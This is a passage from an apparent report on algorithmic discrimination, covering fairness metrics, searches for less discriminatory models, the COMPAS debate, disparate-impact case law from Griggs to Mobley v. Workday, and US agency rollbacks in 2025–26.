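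The reversal is harder to explain. The reweighting was tuned to past cases and may have overcorrected for live applicants who differed from them. Chance may also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The pilot used a new model on new applicants, so the reversal alone cannot separate these explanations.

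In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city was again choosing a biased process.

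### Searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap

Two models can make the same number of mistakes and have very different effects on a group. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in each group would repay.

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 55 who would repay, 15 who would not | 40 who would repay | 40 |
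| Model 2 | 50 who would repay, 10 who would not | 50 who would repay, 10 who would not | 40 |

Model 1 approves 70 people from group A and 40 from group B, while model 2, which is equally accurate, approves 60 from each. Computer scientists call the existence of many equally accurate models "model multiplicity". If a lender is using model 1 and someone finds model 2, the lender could have had the same accuracy without the gap, and model 2 may qualify as a less discriminatory alternative.

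Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a simple way to search for one:

1. Divide the records into three parts.
2. Fit 100 models, each to a different random sample of the first part.
3. Measure each model's gap in selection rates on the second part, and keep the model with the smallest gap.
4. Measure that model's gap again on the third part, which played no role in the choice.

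None of the models needs group membership as an input. The searcher uses it only to measure the gaps. The team tried this on two standard data sets, Adult and German Credit. The task in Adult is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the task in German Credit is to predict who is creditworthy. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the candidates on the third part of the data. The usefulness score rises with the true positive rate and falls with the false positive rate.

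| Data and type of model | Change in gap (points) | Change in usefulness (points) | How often the search picked the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5 | −1.1 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Adult, random forest | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |
| German Credit, decision tree | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | −1.4 | −0.6 | 2% |
| German Credit, random forest | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1% |

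All three reductions in the gap on the Adult data set were statistically significant, and for the random forest the gap shrank while usefulness rose. None of the reductions on German Credit was significant. Picking at random would find the best of 100 models 1% of the time, and the search on German Credit did hardly better than that. The German data set is much smaller, and its gaps were already small.

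Gains can vanish on new data because the search favors models whose measured gaps are small by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and measurements on the second part of the data have random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The model with the smallest measured gap will typically show a gap of about 5 points, but its gap on new applicants will still be 10.

Someone with enough freedom in designing a model can always make it look good on existing records. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves exactly the people in the old data who repaid, and everyone in the new data. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap between groups on the new data, but it is useless. They conclude that an alternative should count only if we can reasonably expect it to do as well on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap. Deciding this takes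 judgement, especially when someone proposes replacing a simple model with a complex one, which is more likely to have fitted the quirks of old data.

When base rates differ, equalising selection rates always makes a perfect model less accurate, but it doesn't have to make a real, imperfect model less accurate. Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 30%, and measure usefulness as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A perfect model scores 1 and selects 500 people from one group and 300 from the other. The way to equalise the numbers that lowers the score least is to select 200 more people from the second group, none of whom have the outcome. The false positive rate is then 200 in 1,200, or 0.17, and the score is 0.83. So for any model that scores 0.83 or less, some rule with equal selection rates is at least as useful. COMPAS scored less than 0.3 in the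 Broward County data. However, such a rule may require knowing people's outcomes in advance, so its existence doesn't mean that anyone can build it.

Finding the least discriminatory model is computationally hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But Laufer and colleagues prove that someone with full information about the population can efficiently approximate that model as closely as they like. They also warn against punishing firms for rejecting a model that later turns out to be better, since an honest search that keeps one of 100 models will sometimes discard the best one.

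A failed search does not prove that a gap is unavoidable. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a test of the hypothesis that no better alternative exists. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that there is one, but failing to reject it may only mean that the data set was too small. Laufer and colleagues' search also keeps the training data and the target fixed. It could not have repaired the health-care score, because a model that predicts illness looks less accurate when it is judged on how well it predicts cost.

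### Matching the repair to the cause

The table lists the main kinds of repair. The first three each target a particular suspected cause, so their success or failure reveals the most about what caused the disparity.

| Repair | When it suits the cause | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Change the target | The model predicts a poor stand-in, such as medical cost for medical need | Bias in how people record the new target, or real differences in it |
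| Collect better data | Records are thin or missing for one group, as in short credit files | Real differences in risk; more records from a biased process repeat its bias |
| Drop or adjust an input | An input misleads about one group, or mainly stands in for group membership | Other inputs that carry the same information; dropping a relevant input also costs accuracy |
| Set cut-offs by group | The same score means different things in each group, or the organisation wants equal rates whatever the cause | The cause itself, and poor ranking within a group; where the law allows it, people with equal scores still get different decisions |
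| Change the product around the model | The scores are sound, but ranking, advertising or display produces an unwanted imbalance | Errors in the scores, and who enters the pool |
| Act outside the system | The gap comes from schooling, policing, housing or earlier hiring | Faults in the model; results may also take years |

A correction that doesn't match the cause of a disparity can make things worse. If a test understates group B's ability because B had less coaching, a lower cut-off for B could improve selection. But if B's applicants are less prepared because their schools were worse, the same cut-off would lead the employer to hire more people who struggle, unless it also trained them. Smart Check's designers adjusted the training data without establishing why nationality predicted errors, so they had little basis for judging whether the correction would suit new applicants.

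### What narrowing a gap costs

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, measured what is lost by requiring equality in decisions about whom to detain before trial. They used 3,377 defendants from the Broward County data and built their own model of the risk of arrest for a violent crime within two years, without race as an input. They then compared ways of choosing whom to detain, each of which detained 30% of defendants.

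A single cut-off prevented more violent crime than any alternative in the table, but it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Each alternative needs different cut-offs by race.

| What the rule equalises | Detained people whom the single cut-off would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

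Violent crime would increase because, out of 1,000 defendants, a court that equalised detention rates would detain 51 lower-risk people and release 51 higher-risk people in their place. If the people released under the single cut-off committed 80 violent crimes, a 9% increase would mean about seven more.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that such claims overstate the loss of accuracy. They trained models on COMPAS data with different balances between accuracy and equality. Equalising the share of people rated low risk reduced accuracy by 31% for Black people and 4.5% for everyone else. Equalising error rates reduced it by only 6% for Black people and slightly raised it for others. They then checked the models that equalised low-risk ratings against later arrests. Their counts for 1,244 people add up to the following totals.

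| | Most accurate model | Equalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 300 | 23 |
| Rated high risk, with no new arrest | 90 | 3 |
| Rated low risk, with a new arrest | 231 | 421 |

The equalised model misses 190 more people who were later arrested, which appears to reduce public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the adjustment does not reduce public safety if it corrects for no more than the racial bias in arrests.

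The two sides therefore disagree about whether arrests reflect offending equally well for Black and white people. Suppose a court releases 100 people from group B, each with a 15% chance of arrest for violence, and detains 100 people from group A in their place, each with a 10% chance. The swap adds five expected arrests. If police catch three-quarters of the offenders in group B and half of those in group A, 20% of each group would offend, and the swap adds no crime. If police catch half of the offenders in both groups, 30% of group B and 20% of group A would offend, and the swap adds ten crimes.

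Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend using arrests for violence by citing research in which the racial make-up of the people arrested matched victims' reports and people's own accounts of their offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite policing records that, after adjustment for neighbourhood and economic conditions, do not support the idea that Black people commit more violent crime. Their clearest evidence is about drugs, where Black people were 29% of those arrested but an estimated 12.5% of users. Their follow-up data also appear to count any new arrest, since 35% of the people had one. Their objection is therefore strong against scores that predict any arrest and weaker against the 2017 estimate, which counted only violence, though neither calculation measures actual offending.

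Even perfect arrest records would not fix another problem with Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's figures. The equalised model reached near-equal rates by rating 98% of people low risk, so its results combine the effect of equality with the effect of detaining hardly anyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number detained. The version that equalised error rates was less extreme, rating 219 people high risk instead of 431, and total mistakes rose only from 292 to 300. But missed arrests rose from 151 to 261 while needless high-risk ratings fell from 141 to 39, so whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

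It is also unclear what counts as a mistake in a mortgage study that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai discuss. A constraint on the model cut the gap in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points and raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494. The false positive rate rose by 362%, but the data recorded lenders' decisions, not repayment. A false positive was therefore someone the model approved but a lender had turned down, and nobody knows how many of these applicants would have repaid.

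## The legal record: which unequal results need a justification

Until 1965 the Duke Power Company let Black employees at its Dan River power station in North Carolina work only in the Labor department, where the highest-paying job paid less than the lowest-paying job in any other department. When it dropped that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma from anyone moving out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act took effect and banned discrimination in employment, the company also began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. Neither requirement referred to race.

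Thirteen Black employees sued Duke Power, and the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in their favor, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), founded the American law of disparate impact. Courts have since had to decide which neutral rules need a justification and how much of a disparity the plaintiff has to explain.

### The diploma and the tests

The Court cited two comparisons. The ratios in the last column follow from its figures.

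| | White | Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in North Carolina who had finished high school (1960 census) | 34% | 12% | 0.35 |
| People who passed a set of tests that included Duke Power's two | 58% | 6% | 0.10 |

The first row covers the whole state, and the second comes from a separate case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, so neither describes people at Dan River. But the lower court had already accepted that white employees did far better on the company's requirements.

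The Court traced the gap to race because North Carolina had long given Black children an inferior education in segregated schools. It asked Duke Power to show that a diploma or a test score was related to the jobs, but not to make up for the schools, which the company had not run.

The company had never studied that, and its own records suggested otherwise. White employees hired before the diploma rule still did their jobs well, though many had not finished school. Between July 1965 and November 1966, non-graduates made up nearly the same share of white employees promoted as of the white workforce. If a diploma mattered much to the work, non-graduates should have been promoted less often. But these employees had experience at the plant, so the comparison is weaker evidence about how a new recruit without a diploma would do.

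The U.S. Supreme Court held that good intent was no defence. It did not find that Duke Power meant to discriminate by adopting the requirements, and the company even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Court also said that Title VII does not entitle anyone to a job regardless of qualifications, and that an employer may use a test that measures "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

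### The three steps of a claim

Justice Kennedy set out the modern test, in its housing version, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc* (2015):

1. The claimant proves that a practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest.
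3. The claimant can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with a smaller discriminatory effect.

In employment cases, the second step requires the practice to be job-related and consistent with business necessity.

The employer who passed 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B would have to justify the test whatever caused the gap, but the cause matters more at the later steps. If the test judged group B less accurately, a claimant could win at step three by offering a work-sample test that identifies suitable people equally well in both groups. If only 36 of group B's applicants would do the job well, compared with 60 of group A's, even a perfect test would give the same impact ratio of 0.6, so the claimant would struggle to find a less unequal alternative that served the employer equally well.

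It also matters who has to prove the third step. In the Texas case, the trial judge required the state to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, and the state lost because it couldn't. An appeals court reversed the decision because the burden belonged to the claimant. With AI systems, the burden is hard for either side to meet. A company can rarely prove that no better model exists, because a failed search doesn't rule one out, and a rejected applicant can rarely find one without the company's data.

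### Whether claimants must explain the disparity

The British Home Office required staff to pass a general skills test before they could apply for promotion to certain grades. The pass rate for Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the rate for white candidates, and the pass rate for candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the rate for younger ones. Gaps that large would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times, and nobody knew the reason for either gap.

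Forty-nine employees who had failed the test claimed indirect discrimination, and the Home Office argued that they had to prove why their groups did worse. The UK Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017). Lady Hale pointed out that no British definition of indirect discrimination since 1975 had required such an explanation. She gave the example of chess, where women have on average achieved lower grades than men and there is no generally accepted explanation why. A job requirement to hold a high chess grade would still put women at a disadvantage.

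She did require a causal link between the test and the disadvantage. But such a disadvantage usually has at least two causes, the employer's rule and some fact that makes the rule harder for one group to meet. That fact may be biological, such as height, or social, such as who looks after children. It need not be unlawful or within the employer's control. Removing either cause would remove the disadvantage.

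The Home Office worried that people who had failed for unrelated reasons would benefit from the claim. Lady Hale answered that an employer can defeat an individual claim by showing, for instance, that the candidate did not prepare or turned up at the wrong place. The court did not decide that the test was unlawful. It sent the case back to a tribunal, where the Home Office could still try to justify the test.

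The same judgment covers the case of Mr Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain whose pay depended on length of service. The Prison Service had put no Muslim chaplains on salaries before 2002, because it thought there were too few Muslim prisoners. Two chaplains who had started on the same day with the same appraisals earned the same. But in April 2011 Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811.

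An appeal tribunal had found no disadvantage because it compared only chaplains hired since 2002. That comparison held length of service roughly equal, so it removed the difference that the pay scale rewards. Economists would call length of service a bad control here. The UK Supreme Court held that the comparison should normally include everyone the rule affects, and that the pay scale did put Muslim chaplains at a disadvantage.

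Mr Naeem still lost. The original tribunal had found the pay scale justified while the Prison Service moved to a shorter one, and Lady Hale saw no error of law that would let her overturn that finding. His case is evidence that counting structural causes does not make employers liable for every gap, since the Prison Service had to justify its pay scale and was able to do so.

EU law is similar, and the British definition comes largely from it. Under the EU's Race Directive of 2000, a neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it "would put" people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. A claimant can therefore rely on a likely disadvantage as well as a recorded one. The Dutch finding against Meta applied the law on indirect discrimination to an algorithm that delivered job advertisements.

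### The American demand for a causal link

In Texas, the non-profit Inclusive Communities Project complained that the state gave developers too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black parts of inner-city Dallas and too few in white suburbs. The trial judge relied on two statistics. From 1999 to 2008, the state approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed homes in areas that were less than 10% white, and for 37.4% of those in areas that were at least 90% white (both figures exclude homes for the elderly). In the city of Dallas, 92% of the homes with credits were in areas where fewer than half the residents were white.

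The second figure is weak evidence about the state's choices because it also depends on where developers propose homes. If they propose 900 homes in such areas and 100 elsewhere, and the state approves half of each, 90% of the approved homes will be in those areas. The first figure is better because it compares approval rates. However, federal law required states to favour poorer areas, so Congress may have caused part of the gap in those rates.

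The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. Kennedy added that a claim based on a statistical disparity must fail unless the claimant can identify the policy that causes it. He called this a "robust causality requirement" and wrote that it protects defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. The case went back to the trial court, which ruled for the state in 2016.

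The American and British courts both require a link between the practice and the disparity. They differ on the background conditions that make a practice harmful to one group, at least as some American judges have read Kennedy's opinion. According to the Pro Bono Desk Manual's *Discriminatory Effect*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepts two kinds of proof. The plaintiff can show that a change in how the defendant enforced a policy caused the disparity, or that the policy made the minority group the dominant group among those affected.

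That is a hard test to meet. Suppose 300 of 1,000 Black renters and 50 of 1,000 white renters hold housing vouchers, and a landlord refuses all vouchers. The policy excludes 30% of the Black renters and 5% of the white ones. Lady Hale would count both the policy and the uneven distribution of vouchers as causes, and ask the landlord for a justification. The claim would probably fail under the Fifth Circuit's test because the landlord did not cause Black renters to hold more vouchers. In *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019), summarised by Justia, the court upheld the dismissal of a challenge to "no vouchers" policies in the Dallas area because the claimants had not alleged robust enough causation.

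Morris-Sammons (2025) argues in *Pleading for Housing Justice* that the requirement has led courts to leave out the history of segregation. The omission could matter in a case like *Griggs*. Duke Power did not cause Black North Carolinians to have fewer diplomas, so a strict version of the Fifth Circuit's test could have ended the case before anyone asked whether the jobs needed a diploma.

A causal requirement has a good purpose, because almost any useful rule, from a minimum credit score to a demand for experience, affects some groups more than others, and defending each one in court is expensive. But if a judge refuses to count a disparity because its causes are outside the defendant's control, the court never reaches the steps meant to separate useful rules from needless ones. For AI systems, this would exclude many of the most common causes of unequal results, because the makers of these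 systems rarely create the differences in schooling, policing or credit history that the systems learn from.

### Needless barriers or pressure to decide by race

Supporters of disparate-impact law argue that it removes barriers that serve no purpose, apparently including Duke Power's diploma rule. Kennedy added that it helps to expose "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus" that a claimant could not prove directly. One of his examples was a rule that restricted rentals to the owner's blood relatives, adopted after Hurricane Katrina in an area that was 88.3% white. A claimant could challenge that rule without direct evidence of racist intent.

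Opponents object first to the legal basis. Justice Thomas wrote in his dissent in the Texas case that *Griggs* rests on "sand". Title VII originally banned actions taken "because of" race, which in his view requires intent, and he accused the Court of putting an agency's preferences above the text Congress passed. For employment, this argument is weaker now than it was in 1971, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

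Their other objection is that a company that fears a lawsuit may adjust its numbers instead of improving its methods. The employer in the earlier example could most easily satisfy the four-fifths rule by lowering the pass mark for group B, but that would be disparate treatment. The 1991 law also specifically bans employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows the conflict in practice. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral promotion exams.

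| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The city could promote only the highest scorers, and no Black candidate had scored high enough for the vacancies then open. It threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. White and Hispanic firefighters who had scored well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4.

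The majority agreed that the pass rates were unequal enough to start a disparate-impact case. But it held that an employer may discard results because of race only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose such a case. New Haven would have lost only if the exams were not job-related, or if it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. The majority found no strong evidence of either. The dissenters thought the city had good reason to doubt the exams. For example, the written part counted for 60% because a union contract set that weight, not because a study of the job supported it.

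The ruling leaves employers more room to design a fair test before anyone takes it, which the Court did not object to. In the Texas case, Kennedy approved of race-neutral efforts to widen opportunity. A company that compares several models before launch and picks an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups probably has a stronger legal position than one that discards a ranking after seeing who came top. The distinction between changes made before and after people apply is less clear for software that its makers update every month, when each new version changes the prospects of people who have already applied.

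The worry about incentives is reasonable, but the cases give little evidence of how often firms respond by basing decisions on race. Kennedy observed that decades of disparate-impact liability in housing had not produced dire consequences, but this was a judge's impression rather than a measurement. The law clearly does not forbid all unequal results. Employers and public bodies can justify them, and the defendant won in both the Texas case and Mr Naeem's.

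### What US agencies dropped and what remains

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact law and start removing it from their regulations. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so its effect in each field depends on whether the rule there came from a regulation or a statute.

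The change was greatest for organisations that receive federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars them from discriminating by race, but only agencies' regulations banned disparate impact. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations, so enforcement depended on the agencies.

The Justice Department repealed its version in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced on 10 June 2026 that it was doing the same, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed on 23 July. Ma (2026) reports in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* that the education rule had mattered most for school discipline, because schools suspend and expel Black students more often. The department will now treat a discipline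 policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional.

In 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed its lending regulation so that it no longer recognises disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The statute does not explicitly mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether it allows such claims, so a private claimant would now find one harder to argue. The Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact cases in August. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that it did so on the grounds that cases without proof of intent exceed its authority and effectively make companies decide by race.

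In employment, the EEOC stopped pursuing disparate-impact complaints in September 2025 and closed its pending ones. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion against the federal guidelines on employee selection, the source of the four-fifths rule. O'Neil (2026), in *Trump Admin Strikes Against DEI on 'Disparate Impact'*, welcomed the opinion as a blow to diversity programmes. By October the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would remove an official measure of disparate impact but leave in place the statute under which people sue.

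The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact regulation. Disparate-impact claims can continue without the regulation because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision interprets the Fair Housing Act itself.

| Field | Source of the disparate-impact rule | Main routes left in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII, as amended in 1991 | Private lawsuits and state agencies |
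| Housing and mortgages | The Fair Housing Act, as interpreted in 2015 | Private lawsuits and state agencies |
| Other consumer credit | A federal regulation, now changed | State law; federal private claims are doubtful |
| Schools and transport bodies with federal funding | Title VI regulations, now repealed | State law, where it applies |

Some states have strengthened their own rules. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact regulations in December 2025, and an Illinois law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if the effect is unintended.

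In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about admissions. The case concerns how to prove intentional discrimination, so it may not settle anything about disparate impact. In *Ricci*, Justice Scalia warned that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, but it has not yet done so.

### Mobley v. Workday

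The most closely watched case about AI hiring is a private lawsuit, so it has continued despite the change in federal policy. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. He sued the company in 2023. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show whether the software rejected him or, if it did, why.

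The EEOC supported Mobley when Workday first tried to have the case dismissed, citing guidance on AI hiring that the agency later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, has also argued for his use of disparate-impact law.

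In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 16 May 2025 that Mobley could invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. She treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as one "unified policy", so the court could examine its effect on older applicants together. The order was preliminary, and she had not yet seen evidence of such an effect.

Lin's latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, let most of the newer claims proceed. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly broke it from its Californian headquarters. That could make one state's law matter across the country. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment,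 but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies the allegations, and says that its technology considers only qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

At this stage a judge assumes that the claimants' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The ruling on proxies therefore establishes that penalising employment gaps might be illegal, but it is not evidence that Workday's software penalises them.

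On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to let other applicants sue as a class. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the case concerns three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, which each employer switches on and sets up for itself. Workday also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined. It adds that the claimants' expert could not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

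The objection to treating the features as one policy has some merit. Records from pymetrics showed that one vendor's models can have adverse impact for some positions but not others, so a single answer for all of Workday's customers might be wrong for most of them. But if each employer required a separate trial, most applicants would have no practical way to sue.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. Suppose employers without the feature interview 10% of younger and 8% of older applicants, and employers with it interview 10% and 6%. The impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but the share of older applicants who get no interview rises only from 92% to 94%, so their individual reports would be almost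 identical.

Looking at the people who joined the lawsuit would not reveal the difference either, because the group includes only people whose applications failed, and calculating a selection rate also requires those who succeeded. Full records of who applied, their ages and who got an interview would make the comparison between the two sets of employers much more informative. The best comparison would follow the same employers before and after they switched a feature on, since employers that choose AI screening may differ from the rest in other ways.

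Workday argues that recruiters make the decisions, but that leaves open whether they follow its software's recommendations. In the laboratory experiment on AI-assisted hiring, people usually followed even severely biased recommendations, but showing that real recruiters followed Workday's would require evidence from each employer. The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027. It will decide who can sue together but leave open whether the software caused anyone's rejection.

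### The Earnest settlement

On 10 July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans. The state alleged that one of Earnest's models used the cohort default rate of an applicant's college, the share of its former students who default on federal loans soon after they start repaying. According to the state, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white ones to be refused or offered worse terms. The state also objected to a rule that automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card, and alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

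A college's default rate is like the district in the training-scheme example. It may predict repayment because the college prepares its students badly for work, or because the rate stands in for race, family wealth or something else missing from the file. To separate these explanations, an analyst could check whether Earnest's own borrowers from high-default colleges defaulted more often than others with the same income and debts. The analyst could also add race to the model and see how much the college's estimated effect shrank. The settlement announcement includes no such analysis.

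Earnest settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the payment is weak evidence of who was right. A lender that sees a 20% chance of losing $10 million in court, and expects to spend $1 million on lawyers, saves money on average by settling for less than $3 million, even if it is fairly sure that its model was lawful. The state also avoids the risk of losing, and neither side has to defend its account of the model under cross-examination. Meta's settlement over housing advertisements is weak evidence for the same reasons, but outside audits of its delivery system provide further evidence.

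Earnest agreed to write down how it governs its AI models, test them for unfair outcomes and report to the attorney general. Those tests could show whether an input such as the college default rate is justified, provided that the company keeps repayment records and looks for alternatives. If the lender and the state keep the results private, other lenders that use the same input will learn only that it can lead to a settlement.
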